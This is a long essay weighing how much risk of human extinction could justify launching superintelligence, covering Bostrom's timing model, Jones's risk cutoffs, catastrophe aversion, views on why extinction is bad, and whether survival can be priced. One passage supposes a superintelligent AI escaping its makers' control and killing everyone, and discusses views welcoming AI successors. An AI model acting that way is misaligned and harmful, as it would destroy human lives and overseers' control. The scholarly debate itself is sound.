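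At this rate of safety progress and 3% discounting, the appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends waiting 2.6 years if the risk starts at 20% and 11.3 years if it starts at 50%. In both cases, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 15%. If safety work achieves nothing, the appendix recommends launching immediately if the risk is 20% and never launching if it is 50%.

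That 15% is probably much too high, even on Bostrom's own terms. His model gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. This produces the right average of 40 years, but among eight billion people it would mean 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, because most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. The model therefore overstates the cost of a short delay about threefold. With the actual death rate in the same formula, it is best to keep waiting until the risk is down to roughly 5%. (This figure would rise somewhat during a long wait, as today's population aged.)

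Bostrom also considers the possibility that safety work will go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In his more detailed models, the best policy is often to finish the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

A treatment for ageing that didn't need superintelligence could justify a much longer wait before launching it. If people were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most of them would still be alive to benefit. He works out what would happen if mortality fell before the launch, but doesn't estimate how likely that is. That likelihood matters because, as in Jones's model, the case for accepting a large risk is much weaker if there is another way to live longer.

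### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to playing Russian roulette. He is responding to writers such as Hunt and Yampolskiy, in their 2023 article *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, and also cites remarks by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A roulette player may be healthy and wins nothing that would lengthen his life, whereas Bostrom's patient has advanced heart disease and perhaps months to live. Surgery might kill the patient, but it might also give him many more years.

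As the surgery comparison suggests, refusing to launch a superintelligence is not safe, because everyone alive will die of something. A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, just as humanity can wait for better safety research. But some people have much more reason to hurry than others. Someone with six months to live who might gain ten years has reason to accept a very large risk. The average person has 40 years left and a child may have 70, so the old and sick have the most to gain from an early launch. Surgeons also know roughly how often a bypass fails because they have done thousands, but there are no past launches of a superintelligence from which to estimate the risk.

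The patient chooses for himself and risks only his own life, whereas a launch would impose the risk on everyone, including those who would rather keep the years they have. Russian roulette differs from a launch in the same way, because the player risks only his own life. A closer comparison might be a doctor who puts an untested drug in a town's water supply, knowing that it will either cure every disease or kill everyone. Even if the drug raises each resident's life expectancy, most people would think the doctor should have asked the residents first.

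An early comment on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised a similar objection, that the analysis ignores the patient's preferences and lets a utilitarian planner schedule the operation. Bostrom answered that someone can work out the trade-offs to inform a choice without settling who should make it. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it means the calculation can show only whether the operation would be good for the patient, which is not enough to justify a surgeon in performing it.

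### What people want from a longer life

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström agrees that a superintelligence with the right goals could greatly extend people's lives, but he doubts that people want this at the level of risk Bostrom considers. If an average person were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, Häggström expects they would be baffled rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is his guess, not a survey result. If he is right, a launch justified by Bostrom's calculation would override people's wishes in the name of their own good, and Häggström rejects such paternalism when the risks are so large.

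People's reluctance need not be irrational, because they care about more than how many years they themselves live. The same online comment mentions wanting one's children to have happy lives and wanting the world not to end. Bostrom replies that people love their parents as well as their children. Concern for the old, which favours hurrying, might therefore roughly cancel concern for the young, which favours waiting. No similar concern offsets the wish for the world to continue, since hardly anyone wants it to end. Bostrom acknowledged in the online discussion that this wish would need a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction.

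Bostrom also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives and a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects. When a critic took the 97% to be an acceptable level of risk, he replied that this was likely to be highly misleading. The simple model shows only that launching at a risk below that level raises life expectancy, and it ignores how the benefits are distributed and whether later years are worth less. He also said that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, only as one possible part of a better view.

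Häggström had expected a defence like this. He calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", and argues that Bostrom is responsible for publishing this half of the analysis while leaving the other half for a future that might never come. He has a point about the presentation, since Bostrom states the surgery comparison as plain fact in the abstract before mentioning the person-affecting stance. But his objection doesn't identify a mistake in the calculation, and a reader who keeps the assumption in mind can still learn from it.

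### Deaths caused and deaths not prevented

The critic who raised the 97% also described a more troubling case, in which 97% of people are killed for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. This would count as worthwhile under the same inequality, because Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. Almost everyone would find the killing monstrous. Yet if the survival of humanity matters at all, it is in one way better than the gamble, because some people are sure to survive.

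Bostrom replied that a lottery would give everyone equal chances but leave them with very unequal lives, which some people think is bad in itself. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the results are the same.

His second reply draws on the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Many deontologists think it is much harder to justify killing someone than letting them die. Pushing a man into a river, for example, is worse than failing to throw him a rope. But this distinction counts against Bostrom's own calculation, which gives a death from heart disease the same weight as a death caused by AI. A company that decides against building superintelligence lets people die of old age, while a company whose AI kills everyone has killed them, even if it didn't intend to, just as a drunk driver can kill someone without intending to.

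We can test how much difference this makes. Suppose a year of life lost through killing counts *k* times as much as a year lost by failing to extend someone's life. A launch puts each person's remaining 40 years at risk and offers 1,360 more, so it is worth it when

(1 − *x*) × 1,360 > *k* × *x* × 40

The cutoff is 97% when *k* is 1, 77% when *k* is 10 and 25% when *k* is 100. To rule out a 1% risk, *k* has to be about 3,400, or 50 if the launch would add only 20 years. So someone who would refuse a 1% risk even for 1,400 years probably treats the rule against killing as a constraint, rather than just giving killing some extra weight.

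The distinction is also less decisive here than in the usual examples, because the people at risk are also the people who would benefit. A surgeon who takes a healthy patient's organs kills him for the sake of others. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious man with a burst appendix may also kill his patient, but he has done nothing wrong if the operation was the man's best chance. For someone close to death, a launch is more like the appendix operation. A healthy 20-year-old who could safely wait ten years for better odds has a stronger complaint against the launch than someone close to death does.

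People who want to stop superintelligence can't always say that they are merely allowing deaths. Someone who holds back a swimmer about to save a drowning man does more than fail to help, and a government that bans superintelligence is holding back a possible rescuer. But it can be right to stop a rescuer whose speedboat might run over everyone else in the water, at least until the boat is made safe. Even if deaths caused and deaths allowed count the same, removing a 1% risk of extinction would be worth a delay of up to about 15 months. A 1% risk to 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as occur in 15 months at the ordinary rate of 170,000 a day.

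## Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it consists of

Suppose one disaster is certain to kill 800 million people, a tenth of everyone alive, picked at random. Another has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion and a 90% chance of killing nobody. As Jones admits, his planner treats the two as equally bad, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. If the second is worse, his cutoffs are too high.

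People may think extinction is worse than the deaths it consists of because they dread very large numbers of deaths at once, or because they think it destroys something besides the lives of those who die. Only the second reason is about extinction itself.

### Many deaths at once

The Kaprun train accident in Austria killed 155 people, and the country observed two days of mourning. In 2010, 552 people died on Austria's roads, and few would call that a catastrophe. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson uses this contrast to ask whether deaths are worse when they happen together. People who think so are catastrophe averse.

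Keeney (1980) made the idea precise in *Equity and Public Risk*. Suppose one risk kills *k* people with probability *p*, another kills a smaller number *k*′ with probability *p*′, and the expected number of deaths is the same (*pk* = *p*′*k*′). By this definition, the first risk is more catastrophic. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death, and a 10% chance of extinction is more catastrophic than the certain loss of a tenth of humanity.

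Keeney also showed that avoiding catastrophes conflicts with sharing risks fairly. In Stefánsson's example, Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village. Either Ann dies for certain, or Ann and Bob each face an independent 50% chance of death. The second option is fairer, but it has a one-in-four chance of leaving the village with no doctor. Let *L*(1) be the badness of one death and *L*(2) the badness of two. A planner who looks only at the number of deaths prefers the fairer option if

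¼*L*(2) + ½*L*(1) < *L*(1)

This simplifies to *L*(2) < 2*L*(1), so two deaths must be less than twice as bad as one. A catastrophe-averse planner thinks they are more than twice as bad, and therefore has to let Ann die.

This conflict matters less for extinction. Keeney assumed that people's risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich criticise this assumption in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* as a poor fit for real catastrophes. In an extinction, everyone's fate is the same. In both of the disasters above, everyone also starts with the same 10% chance of death, so a planner who prefers the first isn't putting more risk on some people than on others. The first disaster does have a less equal outcome, since some people live and others die, but it would be odd to prefer extinction because it leaves nobody better off than anyone else.

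It is unclear how many people are catastrophe averse. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982) compared one certain death in a group with a small independent risk to each member, and found that most people leaned towards the certain death, as a catastrophe-averse person would. But Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed research on a range of social risks and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Attitudes to accidents that leave most of society intact may be a poor guide to attitudes to extinction.

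Catastrophe aversion also can't explain why it would matter much whether a few people survive. Suppose the badness of a disaster rises with the square of the share of humanity it kills. The certain death of a tenth of humanity then scores 0.1², or 0.01, while a 10% chance of extinction scores 0.1 × 1², or 0.1, ten times as bad. But a disaster that kills 99% of people scores 0.98, almost the same as one that kills everyone. Someone who thinks the survival of the last 80 million people would make an enormous difference needs a reason besides catastrophe aversion.

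### What births can replace

One such reason is that survivors can have children. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses this to separate the risk of one's own death from the risk of everyone's. Let *m* be a person's yearly risk of dying while humanity survives, and *M* the yearly risk of extinction. The person's chance of surviving the year is (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*). Someone who cares only about their own life has no reason to treat the two risks differently, because they would die in either case.

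Now suppose the person cares as much about their descendants as about themselves, and let *b* be the birth rate. The weight they put on next year becomes (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*)(1 + *b*). If births exactly replace deaths, (1 − *m*)(1 + *b*) equals 1, so only the extinction term, 1 − *M*, is left. With both risks at 1%, the selfish person discounts next year by about 2%, and the person who cares about their descendants discounts it by 1%.

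The equation is about how much a family has reason to set aside for its future, which can continue after one member dies. It doesn't imply that a new baby makes up for a dead child. Growiec and Prettner also consider a view on which people value descendants only as carriers of their genes. A child carries about half of each parent's genes, so on this view births offset only part of the risk of individual death, and still none of the risk of extinction.

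The same point applies to Jones's comparison, which holds the birth rate fixed. If a tenth of humanity died and the survivors raised population growth by one percentage point, the population would return to its old path in about eleven years. It would never recover from extinction. A planner who counts future people and allows for survivors having more children would therefore think a 10% chance of extinction much worse than the death of a tenth of humanity, even without any special aversion to large death tolls.

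Growiec and Prettner conclude from their model that people who come to believe extinction is likely should care less about the distant future, because they think it is less likely to come. This weakens their reason to spend money now on preventing extinction, unless they trust a measure to work, since it would then lower the risk and restore their reason to plan ahead. This effect may help explain why governments spend so little on such risks, as Chevalier found with asteroids.

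### The last one per cent

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, although it is natural to think the opposite. His reason was that survivors of the first war could rebuild, and humanity might have a much longer history ahead of it than behind it.

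Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, classifies views of extinction by how they judge that last one per cent. Torres separates "Going Extinct", the process in which the last people die, from "Being Extinct", the state of the world afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if people suffer or die early. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, nothing else about extinction is bad, so the last one per cent is just another 80 million deaths. On a further-loss view, extinction is bad for reasons beyond the harm to those who die in it. Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better than ours, usually because of human suffering or the damage people do to nature, though most say it would be wrong to kill anyone to bring it about.

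Supporters of further-loss views disagree about what the loss is. For Parfit, it included all the people who would never live. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that about 500 trillion more people would live if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population and 100-year lifetimes. Their absence is a loss if every additional happy life makes the world better. Many people doubt this, since a couple who decide not to have a child who would be happy don't seem to make the world worse.

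Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, explores a reason that does not depend on the number of lives. He suggests that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth valuing for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. People who value a language in this way want it to survive, but they don't need it to have as many speakers as possible. Likewise, someone can regard the end of humanity as a great loss without regarding every child who is never born as a loss. This view fits Parfit's comparison well, because a war with survivors leaves humanity in existence, but it does not settle how large the loss of humanity would be.

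The philosopher Samuel Scheffler looks instead at what people value now. In a passage that Torres quotes, he argues that to value something is partly to want it to last, and that extinction would end friendship, singing, jokes and everything else that depends on people. He also thinks much of what we do relies on others coming after us. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines someone who knows that they will live a normal life but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. A scientist in that position, working on a cancer cure that is decades away, would have little reason to carry on.

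This argument is persuasive when people can see extinction coming. But their despair is a harm to living people, so it also matters under an equivalence view. Torres, who mostly accepts such a view, points out that the last generation might suffer in ways that victims of other disasters do not. If extinction came without warning, as it does in Jones's models, nobody would have time to despair. The scientist's project would still fail, but it is much harder to say whether that would be bad for a scientist who is already dead.

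Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, but in that case others will outlive them. The philosopher Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks any impartial reasons to keep humanity going will probably turn, in time, into reasons to end it sooner. On his view, the loss beyond the deaths themselves would be real for the people concerned but might not count for an impartial planner.

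Some people think we owe it to earlier generations to continue what they began, such as explaining the universe, ending poverty and achieving world peace. The philosopher Günther Anders wrote that extinction would make the dead die a "second death", because nobody would be left to remember them. We often think we owe things to the dead, such as keeping a promise to a friend who has since died. But unfinished work also gives us a reason to take the gamble, since an AI that ended poverty and sped up science would complete some of it. The duty to remember the dead gives us no such reason, because they gain nothing from our becoming richer.

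### Whether an empty future harms anyone

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, cause pain and early death, and traumatise people who knew it was coming. She accepts only the last two. She argues from contractualism, the view that an act is permissible only if it follows principles that no one affected could reasonably reject. An objection to a principle has to come from somebody, and people who never exist cannot object.

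Finneron-Burns concludes that extinction would not be wrong if it did not harm living people against their will, for example if everyone freely chose not to have children. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Torres quotes, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Finneron-Burns seems closer to the truth about blame, because it is hard to say whom the last generation would have wronged. But an outcome can be sad even if nobody has done anything wrong, as when the last speaker of a language dies, so her argument doesn't rule out a further loss of the kind Frick describes.

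Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that neither contractualism itself nor Frick's theory prevents possible people from having a claim to exist. One argument for this is that most people think a child born into constant agony has a complaint against anyone who knowingly created them, even though the alternative was no life at all. If existence can be bad for someone in this way, it can presumably also be good for them.

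The two cases still differ because the suffering child exists and can complain, but if we don't create a happy child, there is no child to do so. A claim to exist would also have to be very weak, or every couple who stopped at two children would be seriously wronging a third.

A company whose AI killed everyone would have killed eight billion people who wanted to live, which Finneron-Burns and Torres would both consider terrible. They deny only that extinction adds a further loss beyond those deaths, so accepting their views would not change the price in a calculation like Jones's.

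### Happy successors

Some people think that the extinction of our species need not be a loss if conscious, happy AIs took our place. Definitions of "humanity" can hide this view. Torres observes that Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", while the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least our moral status, even non-biological ones. Humanity in these senses might survive even if an AI killed everyone and then flourished. Finneron-Burns remarks in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word in many ways without clear agreement on its meaning, so two people who both want to prevent "human extinction" may want to prevent different things.

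The usual argument for welcoming AI successors starts from total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of everyone's wellbeing. If AIs could feel more intense pleasure than we can, using fewer resources, a world full of them would contain more wellbeing than a world full of humans. Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman call such beings "super-beneficiaries". They also discuss a compromise in which AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans keep the rest, which might be plenty if the total were large enough. Others care more about intelligence than happiness. The computer scientist Rich Sutton said that if humans were holding the universe back, their extinction "would be OK".

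These examples come from AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay that attacks the view. It cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior to us, and another 5% because it would be fitter to survive. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names at AI companies would endorse extinction, but warns that they might still accept some risk of it for an enormous gain in wellbeing.

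The main objection in *Suicidal Compassion* is that people may reasonably care more about those they are connected to. A parent who refuses to swap a daughter for a happier child isn't making a mistake. Frick's view supports a similar reply, because if something is valued for its own sake, a higher-scoring alternative can't replace it.

A total utilitarian will find neither reply convincing, but should still hesitate. Nobody has shown that AIs can feel anything, and a universe of unfeeling machines would contain no wellbeing. An AI that killed everyone would also probably have escaped its makers' control, so we would have little reason to expect it to fill the universe with happiness. Even if it did, eight billion people would still have died early. Torres says this would be more like genocide than the murder of everyone, but it would still be unacceptable.

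### What a further loss does to the price

Jones gives extinction a value of zero. Suppose instead that it has a value of −*E*, where *E* is whatever is lost beyond the welfare he already counts. Let *U*₀ be total welfare without AI, *U*_AI total welfare if AI succeeds, and δ the probability that it kills everyone. The gamble is worth taking if

(1 − δ) × *U*_AI − δ × *E* > *U*₀

The extinction cutoff is the δ at which the two sides are equal:

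cutoff = (*U*_AI − *U*₀)/(*U*_AI + *E*)

For AI that brings 10% growth, with γ at 2, we can set *U*_AI to 1 and *U*₀ to 0.951. If *E* is 0, the cutoff is 4.9%, the same as before. If *E* is 9, extinction is ten times as bad as the planner thought, and the cutoff falls to 0.049/10, or about 0.5%.

The other cutoffs for γ = 2 fall in the same proportion. In each row, *E* is a multiple of welfare after AI succeeds.

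| Gain from AI | *E* = 0 | *E* = 1 | *E* = 9 | *E* = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.49% | 0.05% |
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 3.6% | 0.71% | 0.07% |
| Fivefold consumption, no other growth | 11.8% | 5.9% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 14.5% | 2.9% | 0.29% |

The plain case, a 1% risk for a fivefold gain, still passes when *E* is 9 but fails once *E* is about 11. So people who refuse it because of the further loss must think that loss is many times greater than losing all the welfare in Jones's model. That isn't absurd if they agree with Parfit. If *E* represented Sagan's 500 trillion future people, each counting as much as one of today's eight billion, it would be 62,500, and the highest acceptable risk for 10% growth would be less than one in a million.

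But this calculation assumes that AI would do nothing for those 500 trillion people. If it improved their lives in the same proportion as ours, *U*₀ and *U*_AI would rise by the same factor, and the cutoff would stay at 4.9%. The cutoff depends on how much better off future people would be with AI than without it. Ordinary growth would eventually make them rich anyway, but in Jones's model only AI would lengthen their lives. Parfit's argument is therefore a strong reason not to risk extinction for money, but it could favour a gamble that would permanently improve human life.

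Frick's final value fits the formula better. Humanity doesn't become more worth preserving for its own sake when its income rises, so success wouldn't increase the value at stake. But it is hard to choose a number for *E*, because the idea of final value gives no basis for choosing between 1 and 1,000.

A large *E* can also count in favour of AI. Suppose humanity faces a 2% chance of extinction from something else, and a successful AI would remove this danger. With *E* at 9, the cutoff for 10% growth is then about 2.5%, rather than 0.5%. As *E* grows, the cutoff approaches 2% instead of zero, because the planner cares less about consumption and picks whichever option is less likely to end in extinction. Aaronson defends his 2% with a similar argument.

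A finite *E*, however large, never brings the cutoff to zero. Torres cites estimates of at least 10⁵⁸ future people, most of them digital. If they would live equally well without AI, the cutoff for 10% growth would be roughly 4 × 10⁻⁵⁰, far below the 10⁻³⁰ that Häggström says he would accept. In practice this is close to a ban, but it still allows some risk. Stefánsson explains that expected utility theory always implies that some chance of extinction is small enough to accept, even for a 0.1% rise in world GDP.

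Anyone who denies that extinction has a price has to claim that the loss is unlimited, or that it isn't the kind of thing to weigh at all. Stefánsson mentions that the economist Martin Weitzman assumed there was no limit to how bad a catastrophe could be, and that the philosopher John Broome doubted this because we are a finite species on a finite planet. Broome seems right about most of the losses described above. Even a very long future contains a finite number of lives, and the works of art and unfinished projects that extinction would destroy are finite too.

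The philosopher Hans Jonas makes a stronger claim. According to Torres, he held that humans are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility, so morality would disappear with us. He concluded that we have a duty never to act in ways that destroy the possibility of future human life. No payment can satisfy this duty, but like a constraint against killing, it needs a further argument to cover acts that only risk extinction. Someone who accepts Frick's view could also deny that the value of humanity and the value of consumption belong on the same scale, in which case no number for *E* would be correct.

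## Whether survival and consumption can be measured on one scale

Anyone who assigns a number to *E* assumes that human extinction and a rise in income can be measured on one scale. Some philosophers deny that even ordinary goods can always be measured this way, such as a career in law and a career in music, or a friend and a sum of money. If they are right, the same may be true of survival and consumption.

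The claim that survival and consumption can't be measured on one scale has a weak form and a strong one. In the weak form, we can rank two options but can't say how much better one is. Some writers call such options incommensurable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. This form would leave the economists' argument mostly intact, because someone who can rank a gamble against safety at every level of risk has set the highest extinction risk they would accept. In the strong form, neither option is better, nor are the two equally good.

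### Friends, spouses and money

Most people would refuse a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, and would feel insulted by the offer. The philosopher Joseph Raz thinks the insult shows what companionship is. In his view, only people who believe that companionship and money can't be compared are capable of companionship. He doesn't think companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason. He thinks such people have only chosen a life without it.

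Raz's view depends on how the offer is made. Many people move away from their friends for a better-paid job, though they would refuse cash to stop seeing them. *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang, 2001) extends this to danger. Most people would turn down a lump sum for exposure to a known carcinogen, but many accept a higher wage for a job that involves it. VSL estimates based on wages come from indirect trades like this, so they may be a poor guide to what people would accept in a direct one. The plain case is as direct as an offer can be, so some of the revulsion it causes may be at the bare exchange, and might not extend to a decision about funding an AI laboratory.

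Chang rejects Raz's argument because someone who thinks a friend is worth more than a dollar can surely still be a friend. Chang would also gladly give up her toaster oven to save a stranger's life, which suggests that life and goods can be compared at least sometimes. Her best objection is that incomparability is symmetric, so calling survival incomparable with money shows no more respect for survival than for money. People who call life "incomparable" often mean that it is vastly better than money, which is itself a comparison.

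Chang also limits the debate to money spent on what she calls "mere market goods", such as cars, cruises and fine meals, because a million dollars that would pay for your mother's life-saving operation is worth as much as her life. Consumption in Jones's models has no such limit. For families living on $2,000 a year, five times the income would buy medicine and clean water, which would save some of their children's lives. The case for incommensurability is therefore strongest when the people who gain are already rich, and weakest for an AI that halves the death rate, since lives are then at stake on both sides of the comparison.

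The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that a judgement about which of two goods is worth more overall is true or false only if making it serves some practical purpose. If a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship, she will ask what she owes her mother and her friend, and working out which relationship is worth more won't help her. A regulator could likewise ask what it owes to the people whose lives are at risk and to those whom AI would lift out of poverty, without working out how much consumption a life is worth.

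Chang replies that a purpose for comparing two things can nearly always be found. For example, a charity that can afford to present either a Bach concerto or a Picasso nude, but not both, has a reason to ask which is better. A regulator that has to allow or forbid the gamble also has a reason to ask which option is better, though there may still be no answer.

### The small-improvement argument

Raz's other example, which doesn't depend on anyone feeling insulted, is a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

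The same reasoning applies to extinction. Take a gamble with a 5% risk of extinction and a fivefold rise in income for everyone if it succeeds, and compare it with staying safe at today's income. Someone who has thought hard about both might accept these steps:

1. The gamble is neither better nor worse than safety.
2. The gamble would be better than it is now if it paid each survivor an extra $10 a year.
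3. Even with the extra $10, it is not better than safety.
4. So the gamble and safety are not equally good, because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other.

Jones's planner cannot accept both the first and third steps. With γ at 2 and no other growth, the planner is indifferent at a risk of about 11.8%, so an extra $10 would decide the choice. A person who is still undecided after the $10, and after another $1,000, is not indifferent in this sense.

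The first and third steps are open to doubt. Perhaps one option is better but we can't tell which, in which case a correct cutoff exists even if nobody can find it. Broome's explanation is instead that "better" is a vague word, like "bald". Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't settle it. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that the gamble is better, whereas on Raz's view it is false. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, doubts that vagueness can replace incommensurability and describes a model that allows both. Which of them is right makes little difference to the price of extinction, since neither view gives a single correct cutoff.

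Another possibility is that two things are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal that Chang (2002) defends in *The possibility of parity*. She thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity. Neither was more creative, and their work is too different for them to be equal, but we can still compare them. To show this, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. If the worst can be compared with Mozart, she argues, so can the next one up, and so on up to Michelangelo, because such a small difference couldn't make comparison impossible.

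We can build a similar series for the gamble. A 99% risk of extinction for a fivefold income is clearly worse than safety. If we lower the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point at a time, no single step seems big enough to make the two options incomparable, so the gamble at 5% must still be comparable with safety. This argument is persuasive, but a series of steps that each look harmless can lead to a false conclusion, as in the old argument that a heap of sand always remains a heap because removing one grain never makes the difference.

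### Utility functions that disagree

Expected utility theory normally assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that a person comparing any two options either prefers one or is indifferent. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed the theory without this assumption. He looked for one utility function that gives a higher number to whichever option the person prefers. But this function also gives numbers to options the person can't rank, and the numbers don't show which options those are.

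Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, keep the indecision by using a set of utility functions, *U*. If *E*ₚ(*u*) is the expected utility of option *p* according to function *u*, then

*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if *E*ₚ(*u*) ≥ *E*_q(*u*) for every *u* in *U*

Two options can be ranked only when no two functions put them in opposite orders. This representation requires two standard assumptions: mixing both options with the same third option doesn't change their ranking, and the ranking is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. Continuity excludes lexical priority.

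Suppose a person's set contains two functions that both give extinction a value of 0 and a rich future a value of 100. The cautious function gives today's world 98, so its cutoff is 1 − 98/100, or 2%. The bold function gives today's world 70, so its cutoff is 30%.

| Risk of extinction | Expected value of the gamble | Cautious function (safety = 98) | Bold function (safety = 70) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
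| 1% | 99 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble is better |
| 10% | 90 | Safety | Gamble | No ranking |
| 40% | 60 | Safety | Safety | Gamble is worse |

The gamble is better than the alternative if the risk of extinction is below 2% and worse if it is above 30%. Between those levels, the two cannot be ranked. A slightly better prize doesn't change this. If the rich future were worth 101 instead of 100, the gamble at a 10% risk would be worth 90.9, still well below the 98 that the cautious function assigns to the alternative.

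This range is plausible. Jones's cutoffs for 10% growth run from 1.9% when γ is 3 to 35% when γ is just above 1. A person who sees no reason to favor one of those values of γ over another would have roughly these preferences.

The plain case, with its 1% risk, passes easily. To reject it, a believer in incommensurability has to add functions with cutoffs below 1%. To say that survival has no price in consumption at all, they have to include one function that gives weight only to survival and another that gives it none. These two would disagree about every gamble, so even a 99% risk of extinction that would make the survivors 1% richer would not count as worse than staying safe, though almost everyone thinks it is. Survival and consumption can therefore be incommensurable only over some range of risks and prizes, and anyone who claims this has to say where that range begins.

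People can also be undecided about the risk itself. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) separates indecision about tastes from indecision about beliefs. Someone who has a firm cutoff of 5% but knows only that the risk of extinction is between 1% and 10% also can't rank the options. More research on AI might settle the question for them, but it wouldn't help someone who knows that the risk is 10% and is undecided about what survival is worth.

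The set of functions ranks safety with an extra $10 for everyone above safety alone, because both functions give it a higher value. We couldn't get this result by giving each option a range of values and calling one better when its whole range is higher. In the example, safety would range from 70 to 98, and safety with the extra money would have almost the same range. Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, also argues that ranges of value can't represent parity.

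### Broome's objection to pricing lives

Broome (1978), in *Trying to value a life*, argues that money is the wrong measure for death even if we can rank every option. He begins with a test economists used to judge public projects, which asked how much money would make up for each loser's loss and how much each winner would pay for their gain. If the winners would pay more in total than the losers needed, they could compensate the losers and leave nobody worse off. But money is no use to the dead, so if we ignore what they leave to their heirs, no finite sum compensates a person for being killed. Any project certain to kill someone therefore has an infinite cost.

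The economist E. J. Mishan tried to avoid this by pricing the risk of death beforehand. *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time* illustrates the remaining difficulty, which it calls the "Broome paradox", with the example of a long tunnel. Suppose building the tunnel exposes a million people to a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, and each accepts $100 to bear it. The total cost is $100 million. About ten of them will die, and those ten would have refused any sum if they had known.

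Broome argues that the price is low only because the victims don't know who they are. He imagines that a computer has put their names in a sealed box. If the government opens the box, the project's cost becomes infinite, so the government leaves it shut and approves the project. Under Mishan's method, a project that kills a thousand unknown people would also rank above one that kills a single known person. And if people ignore risks as small as one in ten million, the government of a country of 50 million could kill five citizens at random and count the cost as zero.

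Mishan's defence was that people know their interests best and allow for their own ignorance when they name their price. This is a fair point when nobody could have found out more. But Broome answers that the government does know something useful, which is that somebody will die and that no payment would be enough for that person. He therefore wants to judge a project ex post, by what happens to people, rather than ex ante, by their prospects beforehand.

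Broome still accepts that a project that relieves the suffering of millions could be right even if one person dies in carrying it out. The compensation test can show that a project is good, but a project that fails it isn't necessarily bad. He compares money to roses. If no number of roses could make up for a day of rain, nobody would conclude that fine weather is infinitely valuable.

Economists can also reply by measuring utility instead of compensation, as Jones does. Broome allows this in principle for people who believe in adding up welfare, though he sees no real prospect of doing it in practice. With Jones's figures (γ of 2, and a year of life worth six years of consumption), a person would need about 6.5% more consumption for the rest of their life to accept a 1% risk of dying now. For a 10% risk, their consumption would have to triple. For a risk above one in seven (about 14%), no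 amount would be enough, even though the model gives the person's life a finite value.

In a later lecture, *How to value a person's life*, Broome gives a simpler reason why compensation is a poor measure. Like the roofer at a 50% risk, people get less from each dollar when they may not live to spend it. This seems to help Jones, because a dollar keeps almost all its value at a risk of 1 in 100,000, so money is the least distorted measure when risks are tiny.

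### When the possible victims are everyone

The tunnel will almost certainly kill somebody, whereas the AI in the plain case will probably kill nobody. If a sealed box held the names of those the AI would kill, it would either be empty or list everyone on Earth. There is a 99% chance that people would open it, find it empty and become keener to go ahead. Everybody will also share the same fate, so the company isn't relying on an unlucky minority not knowing who they are. The charge that low prices exploit the victims' ignorance is therefore much weaker here than for the tunnel.

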